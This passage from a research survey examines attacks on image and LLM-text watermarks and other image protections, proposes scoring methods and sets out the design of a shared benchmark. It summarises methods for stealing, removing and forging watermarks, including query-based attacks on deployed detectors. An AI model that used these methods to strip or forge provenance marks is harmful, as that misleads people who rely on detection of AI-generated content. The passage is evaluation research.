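Longer texts can therefore lose more of the signal and still be detectable. With $\gamma = 0.25$ and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, a 200-token text needs about 38% green tokens to be detected, while an 800-token text needs about 32%.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who developed this scheme, tested it without an informed attacker in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). They had people and other language models rewrite marked text, which weakened the watermark, but phrases from the original tended to survive. Even after thorough rewriting by people, the detector could still find the watermark at that false-positive rate with about 800 tokens on average.

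In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev tested an attacker who studies the watermark first. The attacker sends many queries to the marked model and works out which tokens the watermark favours in each context. The attacker can then remove the watermark by using a paraphrasing tool that avoids those tokens, or forge it by using them deliberately. For less than $50, the attacker could do both, with an average success rate above 80%. The schemes they attacked included a version of the one that had held up against rewriting.

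The two results are compatible. A person who rewrites a text without knowing the lists removes green tokens only by accident, so a long text keeps enough of them for the watermark to be detected. Extra length helps detection much less when the person has learned the lists and can remove green tokens on purpose. The two papers report different measures, so we can't tell from their figures exactly how much knowing the lists helped.

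### Forgery

A watermark that is impossible to remove can still fail if someone can forge it. A forger could make a real photo look AI-generated, or make a company appear to have produced a picture it didn't. Removal tests don't measure this risk, and making a detector more tolerant of damaged watermarks may make forgery easier.

Padhi and Ali's *DLOVE* (2024) tested an attack that replaces the owner's message with the attacker's. With full access to the decoder, the attacker can compute the perturbation directly. In the more realistic version, the attacker has a few hundred marked pictures whose messages they know, perhaps from paying for the same watermarking service. The attacker trains a surrogate decoder on other data, fine-tunes it on these pictures and uses it to compute the perturbation. Padhi and Ali tried this on 10,000 pictures per scheme.

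| Watermark | Hidden message | Marked pictures needed | Successful replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDMark | 16 bits | 200 | 98% |
| HiDDeN | 30 bits | 300 | 96% |
| PIMoG | 30 bits | 400 | 93% |
| Hiding Images in an Image | A colour image | 500 | 89% |

The surrogate detector in DLOVE could be used to add a watermark, but the one in WAVES couldn't. The two papers tested different watermarking schemes, and their attackers also had different information. The WAVES attacker knew only whether a picture had a mark, or which of two users it came from. The DLOVE attacker knew the exact message in every picture, so the surrogate could learn how the pixels encode each bit.

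The success rates probably overstate what an uninformed forger could do. The first attempts on PIMoG and Hiding Images in an Image both failed. PIMoG is meant to survive being photographed from a screen, so Padhi and Ali added similar distortions to the surrogate's training. They knew what the scheme was for and could see that their first attempt had failed, but a forger without access to the decoder might know neither. The attack also failed when the old and new messages were very different, unless the perturbation was large enough to leave visible flaws.

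Forging a Tree-Ring mark may not be hard either, even though WAVES failed to do it. *SemBind* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes newer forgery attacks on watermarks embedded in a diffusion model's latent. The attacker knows the algorithm but not the key, and can start from a single marked picture. An older method, which averages many marked pictures to reveal a fixed pattern, mostly fails against these watermarks. Passing only the older test is therefore weak evidence that a watermark can resist the newer attacks.

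A thief can also falsely claim ownership of a stolen classifier by adding a second watermark, so that both parties appear to own it. Lee and colleagues point out that a judge could settle this by asking each side for a working version without any watermark. The owner has one from before the model was marked, but the thief doesn't. The researchers therefore consider earlier tests of this attack unrealistic, and they tested a thief who removes the owner's mark before adding another. In 24 of the 55 models, the thief's mark ended up clearly stronger than the owner's, without too much loss of accuracy.

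### What the impossibility result proves

Many schemes have failed, and *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical argument that, under certain assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible. A strong watermark is one that an attacker with limited computing power can't remove without clearly lowering the quality of the content.

The argument depends on two main assumptions. First, the attacker can judge whether an output is still a good response to the original prompt. Second, the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can turn any good response into any other.

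The attacker starts with the marked output and changes it repeatedly, undoing any change that lowers the quality. This is a random walk through the good responses. After enough steps, the current response depends very little on the starting point. Let $\pi$ be the distribution that the walk approaches and $\delta$ the remaining distance from it after $t$ steps. Then

$$\Pr[V(x_t)=1] \;\le\; \Pr_{x\sim\pi}[V(x)=1] + \delta .$$

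The distribution $\pi$ depends on the prompt and the attacker's changes, but not on the key, so a detector that often flagged responses drawn from it would have a high false-positive rate. If the owner keeps that rate low, the attacker's final response will almost always pass as unmarked. The attacker doesn't need the detector or the key, and doesn't have to know which scheme the owner used.

The result doesn't guarantee quick removal. The walk may take many steps, and the attacker may judge quality poorly. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026) compares recent image watermarks with the older scheme Broken Arrows. It uses a practical version of this attack that stops as soon as the detector no longer finds the mark. Stopping then can save many steps, but the attacker needs access to the detector, which the original argument doesn't require.

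The argument's assumptions are also more plausible for marks that identify AI-generated content than for marks that prove who owns a picture. Someone who wants an unmarked essay or a picture of a crowded street can accept any good one, but someone who steals a photograph usually wants that particular photograph. If the result has to stay close to the original, the walk's endpoint will still depend on where it started, and every acceptable version might still carry the mark.

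### SynthID and other deployed systems

Most of these retests attacked academic schemes with published designs. Lukas, Diaa and colleagues say that attacking a real service would take substantial engineering. Their results, like those from WAVES and DLOVE, therefore don't provide a removal rate for Google's SynthID.

Gowal and colleagues, who developed SynthID-O, report a 99.98% detection rate for it under common transformations. That figure doesn't cover an attacker who develops an attack using a surrogate key or adjusts an image based on the detector's output.

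Keeping the design secret makes the first of those attacks harder, but only if all the important parts are secret. *WAVES* warns that OpenAI's DALL·E 3 used a public encoder and decoder, though the company trained the rest of the model itself. If such a service used Tree-Ring, an attacker could use the public encoder to compute perturbations. Perturbations computed this way removed nearly all Tree-Ring marks at the highest strengths tested.

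The second attack depends on who can use the detector. In November 2025, Google began letting people upload a picture to its Gemini app and ask whether it carries a SynthID watermark. This helps readers check suspicious pictures, but attackers can use the answers too. How much the answers help them depends on how many pictures one person can check and whether the app reveals anything beyond yes or no.

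## Can protections with different aims be measured on one scale?

A retest of a style cloak may measure the share of viewers who prefer one picture to another, while a retest of a watermark may measure the share of marked images that a detector finds. To rank the two protections, someone has to convert both results into a common measure. Two papers from 2026 tried to provide one. The first sorts protections by the kind of evidence behind them, and the second turns every result into a single number.

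### Three axes and their labels

Zhang and colleagues compare all five families of protection along three axes, each with three levels.

| Axis | What it grades | Levels, from least to most demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Transferability | The access to the target under which researchers built and checked the protection | White-box, gray-box, black-box |
| Adaptability | The manipulations that the protection has survived in tests | Static (a fixed pipeline), routine (such as compression), adaptive (countermeasures aimed at the protection) |
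| Deployment readiness | How mature the evidence is | Laboratory, external (commercial services or human users), operational (sustained use) |

Zhang and colleagues write that these axes let robustness claims "be weighed on one scale", but in the same conclusion they call evaluation "still incommensurable in practice". The two statements would be consistent if the axes graded the evidence for every family in the same way, but in their tables the grading differs between families.

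| Family | Adaptability labels | Deployment labels |
|---|---|---|
| Face filters | Non-Interactive, Content-Adaptive, Reversible | Client-side Pre-upload, Platform / Cloud-side, Physical Device-side |
| Unlearnable examples | Non-Adaptive; Transformation, Training-Pipeline or Purification Resistant | No Deployment Evidence, Workflow Design, Application Scenario, External Evaluation |
| Generative safeguards and CAPTCHAs | Static, Routine, Adaptive | Laboratory, External |
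| Provenance | No Adaptive Eval., Media Transformations, Model Adaptation, Evidence Manipulation | Lab-only, Benchmark-scale |

Only the generative safeguards and CAPTCHAs use the levels as defined. For face filters, "Reversible" means that an authorised person can recover the original photo, which is a feature rather than a test result. It may even be a weakness, because an attacker can try to recover the photo too. The deployment labels for face filters indicate where the software runs, so SocialGuard, which succeeded against live commercial recognition services, has the same label as filters that nobody tested outside a laboratory.

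The transferability column also changes meaning. For provenance methods, it records what access someone needs to prove misuse, so "gray-box" there has nothing to do with surrogates. Zhang and colleagues do say that each family gets its own vocabulary. Separate vocabularies help readers understand one family but prevent comparisons between families.

Even safeguards with the same label can be backed by very different evidence. Zhang and colleagues label 13 of the 34 generative safeguards "External". DORMANT has the label because of tests on six commercial animation services, and DLADiff has it because of ratings from ten volunteers.

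The axes are still useful for separating claims that papers conflate. Some papers describe a change of target model as robustness to "shift". Zhang and colleagues call this transferability and use adaptability only for changes to the image, which distinguishes transfer tests from removal tests. The labels also make missing evidence easy to see. For example, the evidence for PhotoGuard comes from white-box, static laboratory tests, and no generative safeguard has operational evidence.

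But the levels on each axis are ordered without defined distances between them, so they can't produce an overall ranking. DIA, an editing protection, is gray-box, adaptive and laboratory. Semantic Mismatch, another editing protection, is black-box, static and external. Each ranks higher than the other on at least one axis, and the axes provide no way to weigh these advantages against each other.

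### PREEMPT's survival ratio

In *PREEMPT*, Tang and Bharati (2026) measured eight protections under the same conditions. Four are perturbations (PhotoGuard, Mist, AdvDM and SDST) and four are watermarks (Robust-Wide, TrustMark, VINE and WAM). The test pictures showed celebrity faces, paintings and everyday objects. All four perturbations had a budget of 12/255.

Most tests apply a single edit, but people often edit a picture several times. Tang and Bharati therefore built chains of four edits. A simple chain repeats one kind of edit, changing the picture's content, attributes, style or spatial layout. A mixed chain combines such edits with routine processing, such as compression, cropping or mirroring. The main results come from InstructPix2Pix, an editor that follows written instructions.

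After $d$ edits, they take a measurement $S(d)$. For a watermark, this is bit accuracy. For a perturbation, it is the similarity between the edited picture and the original, as judged by a network suited to the subject, such as a face-recognition model for faces. They then divide by the value for the protected picture before any edit:

$$\tilde{S}(d) = \frac{S(d)}{S(0)} .$$

They call this the Protection Survival Ratio (PSR). Averaging it along the chain gives one score per protection. *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation* (2025) uses PSR to mean Protection Success Rate, a different quantity.

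Tang and Bharati report that one-edit results poorly predict results for longer chains of edits. Mist was among the strongest perturbations after one edit but ranked lower by the fourth, while AdvDM and SDST ranked higher. Across methods and chains, the one-edit score explained only about 16% of the variation in the chain score ($R^2 \approx 0.16$).

### Why the ratio ranks AdvDM below no protection

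The ratio has a serious problem, visible in the paper's own figures for a single content edit. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures. The gap is the unprotected picture's similarity after the edit minus the protected picture's.

| Protection | Similarity before the edit | After the edit | Survival ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.760 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Mist | 0.901 | 0.505 | 0.56 | 0.255 |
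| PhotoGuard | 0.900 | 0.490 | 0.54 | 0.270 |
| SDST | 0.909 | 0.458 | 0.50 | 0.302 |
| AdvDM | 0.872 | 0.267 | 0.31 | 0.493 |

A perturbation is meant to spoil the edit, so lower similarity means stronger protection. AdvDM lowered similarity the most, yet it has the worst ratio, below even that of an unprotected picture. Ranking the four perturbations by the gap instead exactly reverses their order.

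The published rankings seem to have the same problem. AdvDM had the lowest similarity for all four kinds of edit, yet it starts last on the simple chains and then climbs. If low similarity counted as strong, AdvDM would start first and couldn't move up, and Mist, which had the highest average similarity of the four protections, could hardly be among the strongest. AdvDM probably starts last because it disrupts the first edit so badly, and then climbs because it has little similarity left to lose.

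Dividing by $S(0)$ adds a second distortion. Before any edit, there is no misuse to disrupt, so $S(0)$ measures how much the perturbation altered the picture. Suppose two perturbations both leave an edited picture with a similarity of 0.45. If the similarity before the edit was 0.90 for the first and 0.75 for the second, their ratios are 0.50 and 0.60. The second gets the better score because it damaged the picture more before the edit.

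Because an edit lowers similarity even without protection, Tang and Bharati also ran unprotected pictures through the same chains and reported the gap, which was positive for the perturbations they tested. This is good evidence that the perturbations have an effect, but it doesn't correct the survival curves or the rankings, which use the ratio.

The same control shows that much of the pattern in their other results comes from editing itself. On simple chains, the first edit accounted for 63% to 93% of the total fall in the ratio, which they interpret as protection degrading mostly at the first edit. But unprotected pictures also fell from 1.000 to an average of 0.729 after one edit and to about 0.49 after four, so the first edit accounted for roughly 53% of that fall too.

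The $R^2$ of 0.16 is also hard to interpret. Each method has one single-edit score but a separate chain score for each type of chain. The single-edit score can't account for the difference between a method's scores on mixed and simple chains, so all of that variation counts as unexplained. Single-edit tests may well be a poor guide to longer chains, but this $R^2$ doesn't show how poor a guide they are.

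For watermarks, a higher ratio does mean greater robustness, but complete failure doesn't bring the ratio to zero, because guessing gets about half the bits right. VINE and Robust-Wide both started with a bit accuracy of 1.000. After cropping, VINE's was 0.504 and Robust-Wide's was 0.539. After mirroring, they were 0.465 and 0.452. The resulting ratios of about 0.5 could be mistaken for half of each watermark surviving. Averaging the ratio over six routine operations gives both watermarks about 0.83, which hides their complete failure under cropping and mirroring.

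### Low similarity doesn't always mean a failed edit

The gap fixes the direction of the scale, but it still measures how different a picture is, not whether the person editing it got what they wanted. An earlier study, *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (Tang, Ayambem and colleagues, 2025), tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 edits of everyday photos protected with PhotoGuard. Between 54% and 68% of these edits followed the prompt at least as well as edits of the unprotected photo, depending on the prompt and the measure.

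They attribute this to the editor replacing noisy areas with new content guided by the prompt, so a perturbation can give the prompt more influence. That might suit someone who wants a convincing new scene, but not someone who wants a fake photo of a particular person, if the face no longer matches. Whether the same fall in similarity counts as a success for the protection therefore depends on the misuse.

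*Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (2025) proposes counting failed edits. A language model that can interpret images judges whether each edit fails to match the instruction or looks badly degraded. The Immunization Success Rate is the share of edits that fail in either way. *SPIN* reports this rate using the consensus of two such models. A success rate is easier to understand than a similarity score, but it doesn't show how badly each edit failed, and it depends on which model does the judging. It also needs a baseline, because some edits of unprotected pictures fail too.

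### Anchored scores

One way to include the baseline is to rescale every result between two reference points, or anchors. Let $m$ be the measurement after an attack, $m_{\text{clean}}$ the same measurement for an unprotected picture after the same treatment, and $m_{\text{full}}$ the measurement for the protected picture before the attack. The share of the protective effect that remains is

$$A = \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{full}}} .$$

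The formula works for measures with different units, whether protection raises or lowers them. For AdvPaint in the EditorClean experiment, Zhao and colleagues measured a PSNR of 13.83 dB before purification, 19.35 dB after it and 19.58 dB for clean photos that went through the same purifier. The remaining effect is $0.23/5.75$, or 4%. Protection raises FID instead of lowering it, and the corresponding values are 78.75, 21.07 and 19.30, so the remaining effect is 3%.

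For bit accuracy, the lower anchor is 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. Robust-Wide's bit accuracy of 0.539 after cropping therefore becomes 8%. This describes the result much better than a survival ratio of 0.54, which suggests that about half the watermark survived.

These percentages depend on the choice of anchor and scale. Clean photos that had only gone through JPEG compression scored 22.23 dB. With that figure as the clean anchor, AdvPaint would appear to keep 34% of its effect instead of 4%, because the formula would count the purifier's damage as part of the protection's effect. A result of 16.7 dB would be halfway between AdvPaint's anchors in decibels, but only 34% of the effect would remain if measured by mean squared error.

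Anchoring the scale to a protection's own starting point also means the score doesn't reflect how strong the protection is. Suppose unprotected photos give a facial match of 0.60. One cloak lowers the match to 0.50 and keeps it there after compression, so it scores 100%. Another lowers it to 0.10, and compression raises it to 0.30, so it scores 60% even though it still protects better than the first. Researchers could avoid this by using a common upper anchor, such as the typical match between two strangers. If a protection had no effect before compression, anchoring to its own starting point gives no usable score, because the denominator is close to zero.

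Anchored scores are most meaningful to compare across families near the bottom of the scale, where a score close to zero means little protection is left, whatever the protection was for. In the middle, the same score can have very different consequences. A 100-bit watermark at 50% still has 75% of its bits right, and a detector that allows one false positive in 1,000 would nearly always find it. An edit that is 50% spoiled might be useless or good enough to fool someone.

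### The attacker's cost

Processor time and money are measured in the same units whatever a protection is meant to do. Zhang and colleagues argue that when an attacker with enough resources can remove a protection, researchers should stop promising prevention and instead measure the extra resources the protection makes an attacker use, the authorisation it can grant or withhold, and the evidence it leaves. For unlearnable examples, they suggest counting the extra data, computing and queries that a scraper needs to train a usable model.

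In *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) studied a model whose provider trains it to cooperate with a protection tool, so that protected pictures come out as a high-contrast pattern. Anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to undo this. They measured the effort this takes as the number of epochs (passes through the attacker's training pictures) until protection fell to the level of an ordinary model. They measured protection as the LPIPS distance between edits of protected and clean pictures, which was 0.225 for the ordinary model.

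| Provider's training | Protection before the attack | After 20 epochs | Epochs until removal | Fidelity on unprotected pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.751 | 0.118 | 1 | 30.9 dB |
| With short simulated attacks | 0.764 | 0.107 | 1 | 29.8 dB |
| With long simulated attacks | 0.743 | 0.622 | More than 20 | 25.7 dB |

The three versions look interchangeable in the first column, but the effort needed for removal clearly separates the third from the other two. Kang and colleagues describe the improvement as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security", and they didn't tune any attack against the defence. The measured effort is only that of the easiest attack that anyone has tried. Two schemes that both outlast the test would also both be recorded as "more than 20", so the measure can't rank them.

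Papers also measure what an attack requires in different units. *BridgePure* (2024) counts the pairs of protected and unprotected copies that leak to an attacker. With 100 pairs, its purifier restored accuracy to 93% on CIFAR-10 but only 50% on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories. Leaked pairs can't be converted into epochs, and even the effect of a given number of pairs depends on the dataset.

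As with a shared purifier, attackers also need less effort per image when they can reuse their work. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) describes an earlier watermark defence in which an attacker who recovers the secret transformation can use it in any number of later attacks.

Protections also differ in how long they take to apply. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* reports that MetaCloak took 1,667 seconds to protect an image, while another optimised perturbation took 10.4 seconds on the same processor. If both took an attacker the same effort to remove, most people would prefer the faster one. But measures of time and effort don't show how much harm follows once an attacker removes the protection.

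### Ranking only when one scheme wins on everything

The most cautious option is to report several measures and rank one scheme above another only if it is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. Otherwise, the two stay unranked, so the ranking is partial. This method doesn't require deciding how much of a gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another. It can also use levels, such as white-box and black-box, that have an order but no defined distance between them. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) develops a more elaborate version for comparing classifiers across many datasets on both ordered and numerical criteria.

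If lower similarity counts as better, AdvDM ranks above the other three perturbations across PREEMPT's four kinds of edit, and PhotoGuard ranks above Mist. SDST does better than both PhotoGuard and Mist on content edits but worse than both on style and spatial edits, so it is unranked against them. This ranking is incomplete, but it doesn't depend on how the edits are weighted.

The ranking is also fragile, and disappears if the comparison includes similarity before any edit, as a rough measure of how little each perturbation alters the picture. AdvDM is worst on this measure, so it no longer ranks above any other protection. PhotoGuard no longer ranks above Mist because its similarity is 0.900 and Mist's is 0.901.

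The more measures a comparison uses, the less likely one scheme is to win on all of them. If two schemes were equally likely to win on each of $k$ unrelated measures, the chance that one would win on all of them is $2^{1-k}$, which is 25% for three measures and 0.2% for ten. Real measures overlap, so the chance usually falls more slowly, but a developer who wants to avoid losing a comparison can always add another measure.

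Counting small differences as ties makes some protections easier to rank. Kang and colleagues tested three versions, none of which can be ranked against another if every digit counts. If LPIPS differences below 0.03 count as ties, the basic version ranks above the one with short simulated attacks, because the two tie on protection and the basic version has better fidelity. This tolerance is reasonable because a second run of the strongest version kept 0.495 after the attack instead of 0.622. The version with long simulated attacks still can't be ranked against the other two. It resists removal much better but damages ordinary pictures more, and whether that is worthwhile depends on who uses the model.

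The same kind of trade-off appears within a single method. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* reports a study in which 20 people compared several protections, including its own at budgets of 10/255 and 16/255. Their ratings showed a trade-off between invisibility and effectiveness, so a partial ranking would not place either budget above the other and would leave the choice to the image's owner.

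Protections from different families share even fewer measures on which to base a partial ranking. A face cloak and a watermark can both be scored on visibility and time per image, but a watermark has no result for preventing a facial match, and a cloak has none for proving where a photo came from. A cloak that is faster to apply and harder to see still wouldn't rank above the watermark for someone who needs that proof.

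## What must a shared benchmark include?

Even a good scale can't rank two protections if one team tested portraits against compression and the other tested paintings against a purifier. Researchers who defend image classifiers had a similar problem and partly solved it by agreeing on a common test.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Teams that trained robust classifiers used to choose their own attack and its settings, so a weak attack could make a classifier look strong. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks into a fixed set called AutoAttack. Two follow the gradient of the classifier's error, each with a different formula for that error. The third looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The fourth uses no gradients, so it can still work on a classifier that hides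 them. Croce and Hein fixed every setting at the same value for all datasets and models, so a tester has nothing to adjust.

In tests, some of AutoAttack's four attacks failed badly on certain classifiers, but at least one always worked well. Even attacks with similar success rates often succeeded on different images. AutoAttack therefore counts an image as safe only if the classifier gets it right under all four.

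*RobustBench* (2020) added a public leaderboard. Classifiers in the same ranking are tested with AutoAttack on the same dataset, with the same limit on pixel changes, so readers can directly compare adversarially trained models from different groups. By 2022, the leaderboard covered more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). It listed each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack. A stronger adaptive attack can lower the second figure without changing the standard test.

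RobustBench is still the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but *VanillaBench* (2026) points out that it lists only robust models and no ordinary ones, so readers can't see how much accuracy a model lost in becoming robust. *VanillaBench* adds the missing baselines and finds that the newest robust models still lag well behind ordinary ones, especially on harder datasets. A benchmark for image protections needs a similar baseline, the result for unprotected photos.

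RobustBench also covers a narrower problem than image protection. Its attacker may only change pixels within a limit, and an attack's success always means a wrong label. A developer submits the classifier that has to withstand the attack, whereas someone protecting an image has to defeat models they may never see.

### A contest to remove watermarks

Erasing the Invisible, a competition at NeurIPS 2024, asked outside attackers to remove watermarks from images while preserving image quality. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) describes the rules. Each of the two tracks had 300 marked images. Contestants in the "beige-box" track knew the watermarking algorithm but not its parameters, while those in the black-box track had no prior knowledge of the watermark. The detection score was the share of images that the detector still flagged at a false-positive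 rate of 0.1%. Contestants could submit up to five attempts a day in each track.

*Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) describes the entry that finished fifth out of 65. The attack removed the watermark from all 150 test images, which puts the true detection rate below about 2% with 95% confidence. Its quality-loss score was 0.130 (lower is better). The first four teams couldn't have removed the watermark from more images, so they presumably ranked higher because they damaged the images less.

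StegaStamp had been the most robust of the three watermarks in *WAVES*, where it remained detectable 94% of the time on average after a diffusion model regenerated the picture. The conditions differed, but this large gap suggests that a benchmark can gain a lot from attackers who know the scheme and have a reason to keep trying. However, the contest scored only removal, not forgery.

### Unlearnable examples and the share of protected data

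In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) built standard tests for a related problem, data poisoning, in which someone alters training data to make a model fail. They found that results depended heavily on the test conditions, and that existing poisoning methods might not work in realistic ones. APBench, a later benchmark, tests different kinds of unlearnable examples against a common set of countermeasures.

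A shared benchmark must fix the proportion of training data that carries the protection. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) measured the effect of this proportion on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of protective noise. The table gives the trained model's accuracy, so a lower number means stronger protection.

| Share of images protected | AUE | T-AAP | UT-AAP |
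|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75.6% | 82.1% | 84.2% |
| 90% | 82.2% | 86.6% | 89.2% |
| 80% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 91.2% |

When the unprotected share rose from 5% to 20%, the model gained 12 percentage points with AUE, and the gap between AUE and UT-AAP shrank from 8.6 points to 3.6. A scraper will often have some clean images, but a benchmark with only protected images would miss both effects. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) presents a noise designed for partly clean data and reports that it still works in that setting.

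### What the existing tests cover

The next table compares five shared tests. Hidden targets mean different things for the two kinds of protection. A benchmark should test a perturbation on models that the perturbation's developer didn't know about, and test a watermark against attackers who can't see inside the detector.

| | RobustBench | Erasing the Invisible | *WAVES* | PREEMPT | Ye and colleagues |
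|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden targets | No; developers submit the classifier | Yes; the detector | Mostly; one attacker had the generator's encoder | No; two public editors | No; one public pipeline |
| Common data | Yes | 300 images per track | Three sets of 5,000 images | Faces, paintings and objects | 50 people and 50 artists |
| Visibility control | Fixed pixel limit | Scores damage from the attack | Eight measures of damage from the attack | Same ε for all perturbations | Same ε, at four levels |
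| Informed attackers | Through the best known accuracy | One of two tracks | None who knew the algorithm | Purification, in the supplement | None |
| Forgery | Not applicable | No | One family of attacks | No | Not applicable |
| Versioning | Running leaderboard | One contest | No schedule of retests | No schedule of retests | Public code, no schedule of retests |

No single test covers the whole list. Tang and Bharati come closest to comparing perturbations with watermarks, but they leave targeted purification to PREEMPT's supplement. They argue that purification is a different question, because PREEMPT measures how long a protection lasts under ordinary editing. That is reasonable for a study of everyday use, but a reader who looks only at the main results could mistake a protection that survives editing for one that survives an attack.

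### Attackers, targets and images

A benchmark should list exactly what each attacker has, such as the algorithm, the public tool, some original photos or a number of detector queries. Short labels aren't enough because papers use them differently. Zhang and colleagues call a test "static" if it has a fixed pipeline and no manipulation. *Beyond Full Poisoning* calls a countermeasure static if the scraper doesn't know about the protection, even if the scraper uses adversarial training. Adversarial training defeated the original unlearnable examples, so "static" can describe one of the easiest tests or one of the hardest.

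Some target models should stay hidden from the protector until the test is over. A developer who knows the targets can add them to the surrogates, and the result then says little about an unfamiliar model. The number of hidden models matters as well. Suppose a protection fails on 20% of the editors that people use. If the organisers pick $k$ editors at random, the chance that none of them reveals the failure is

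$$0.8^{k},$$

which is 51% for three editors and 11% for ten. Real editors share components, so ten closely related ones would reveal much less than this formula suggests. The organisers should choose models with different encoders and denoisers. After each round, they can publish the hidden models so that others can check the results, then replace them with newer ones.

A watermark's owner supplies the detector, so the developer doesn't have to prepare for an unfamiliar one. The benchmark's organisers can instead hide part of the attack suite from the developer.

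The people and artworks should also be new to the target models, because familiar subjects can distort the results. CelebA-HQ, VGGFace2 and WikiArt have been public since 2018 or earlier, so current models may have trained on them. The organisers would need unpublished pictures made after the models' training data ended, and would have to replace them regularly, because a published test set can end up in the next model's training data.

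### Visibility and scoring

Protections with the same perturbation budget ε can differ in visibility, and their ranking by visibility can change with ε. When Ye and colleagues protected faces with eight methods, FSGM caused the second-largest distortion at ε = 4/255 but the smallest at 16/255, as measured by PSNR.

A fairer benchmark would set each protection's strength by what people notice. Viewers could see the clean and protected versions side by side and pick the altered one; guessing would give 50% correct. The organisers could adjust every tool until viewers are right 60% of the time, separately for faces and paintings. With 1,000 independent judgements, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. This test is strict because people who see a posted photo rarely have the original next to it.

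Perturbation results need anchored scores, and watermark results need a detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. Bit accuracy isn't comparable across watermarks even within PREEMPT, because one watermark carried four characters and another carried 100 bits.

Every score also needs a range of uncertainty. Tang and Bharati sampled their edits with a single random seed, which makes the experiment repeatable but doesn't show how much the results would change with other edits. Another common mistake is to treat every photo as independent, although photos of the same person tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a test covers $n$ people with $m$ photos each, and results for the same person have a correlation of $\rho$. The test then contains about as much information as

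$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent photos. With 200 people, four photos each and a correlation of 0.5, the 800 photos are worth only 320.

### A fixed suite and outside attackers

A fixed attack suite gives every protection the same minimum test, but the organisers have to distribute it as working code. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) found that a list of attack names isn't enough. Its benchmark, AttackBench, ranks attacks on classifiers rather than ranking defences. It covers 102 attacks, nine networks and two datasets, and allows each attack the same number of passes through the network.

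For each perturbation size $\epsilon$, let $R_a(\epsilon)$ be the classifier's accuracy under attack $a$, and let $R_*(\epsilon)$ be its accuracy under the best combination of all the attacks. The score depends on the area between the two curves,

$$\int \big(R_a(\epsilon)-R_*(\epsilon)\big)\,d\epsilon .$$

An attack that matches the best combination at every size has an area of zero and scores 100%. On CIFAR-10, the APGD attack scored 90.9% with one software library and 26% with another. AutoAttack's two gradient attacks are versions of APGD, so a faulty implementation could make even a standard suite's results misleading.

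The organisers of a protection benchmark could use this kind of score to find attacks that aren't worth running, but they shouldn't drop an attack just because its average is poor. Shuffling neurons removed the DeepSigns watermark but none of the others, so that attack would have had a very poor average.

Each protection needs attacks built by people who didn't develop it. The organisers should limit computing time and detector queries. They should publish the best result, the effort that went into it, and the number of teams that tried.

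### Forgery, false alarms and combined signals

A benchmark for watermarks also needs a forgery test and a false-positive test. The false-positive test should include images from other companies' generators as well as ordinary photos. Both tests must use the same detection threshold as the removal test. Otherwise, a developer could use a low threshold to show that a watermark is hard to remove and a high one to show that it is hard to forge.

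Papers have been inconsistent about thresholds. Of the six earlier evaluations that *WAVES* lists, three reported only bit accuracy and one used a measure that averages over all thresholds. The other two reported detection at a false-positive rate of 1%, ten times the rate in *WAVES*.

Real pictures may also carry more than one signal. An artist might cloak a painting before uploading it to a platform that adds a watermark. The watermark could weaken the cloak, and the two changes together could be visible even if neither is visible alone. Tang and Bharati's study tested both perturbations and watermarks, but not together in one picture. To measure the interaction, the organisers need four versions of each picture: one with neither signal, one with only the first, one with only the second and one with both. They should also say which signal was added first, because the second tool processes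 a picture that the first has already changed.

### Dates and retests

Each result should name the tool version, the benchmark edition and the date. The organisers should also keep the protected files so they can attack them again a year later and see how well photos that people have already posted are still protected. They can test what a new user would get by protecting the original photos again with the newest version of the tool.

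AttackBench can add a new attack to its rankings without rerunning the earlier attacks. A protection benchmark could retest its stored files in a similar way, running just the new attack and updating a result only where that attack does better.

### A sample record

Suppose a company releases Larkspur 1.2, a tool that adds to a portrait both a perturbation against fine-tuning and a watermark that identifies the photo's owner. The tool and the numbers in its record below are invented.

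The perturbation's score is the share of the protective effect that remains. At 0%, the model copies the face as well as it would from unprotected photos that had the same treatment. At 100%, the generated face matches the person no better than a stranger's would. The watermark's score is the share of marked photos that the detector finds. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Part of the record | Perturbation | Watermark |
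|---|---|---|
| Claim | A model fine-tuned on the photos can't reproduce the face | The owner can show that the photo is theirs |
| Edition and date | 2026-B, 14 September 2026 | Same |
| Attacker's knowledge | The algorithm and the public tool | The same, plus 1,000 yes-or-no answers from the detector, but no key |
| Images | Four new photos of each of 200 consenting people | The same 800 photos, plus 100,000 unmarked ones |
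| Models | Surrogate: Stable Diffusion 1.5; four hidden targets | The owner's detector |
| Visibility with both signals | Viewers pick the altered photo 60% of the time (57–63%) | Same |
| No attack | Surrogate: 80% (77–83%); worst hidden target: 50% (45–55%) | 99.9% |
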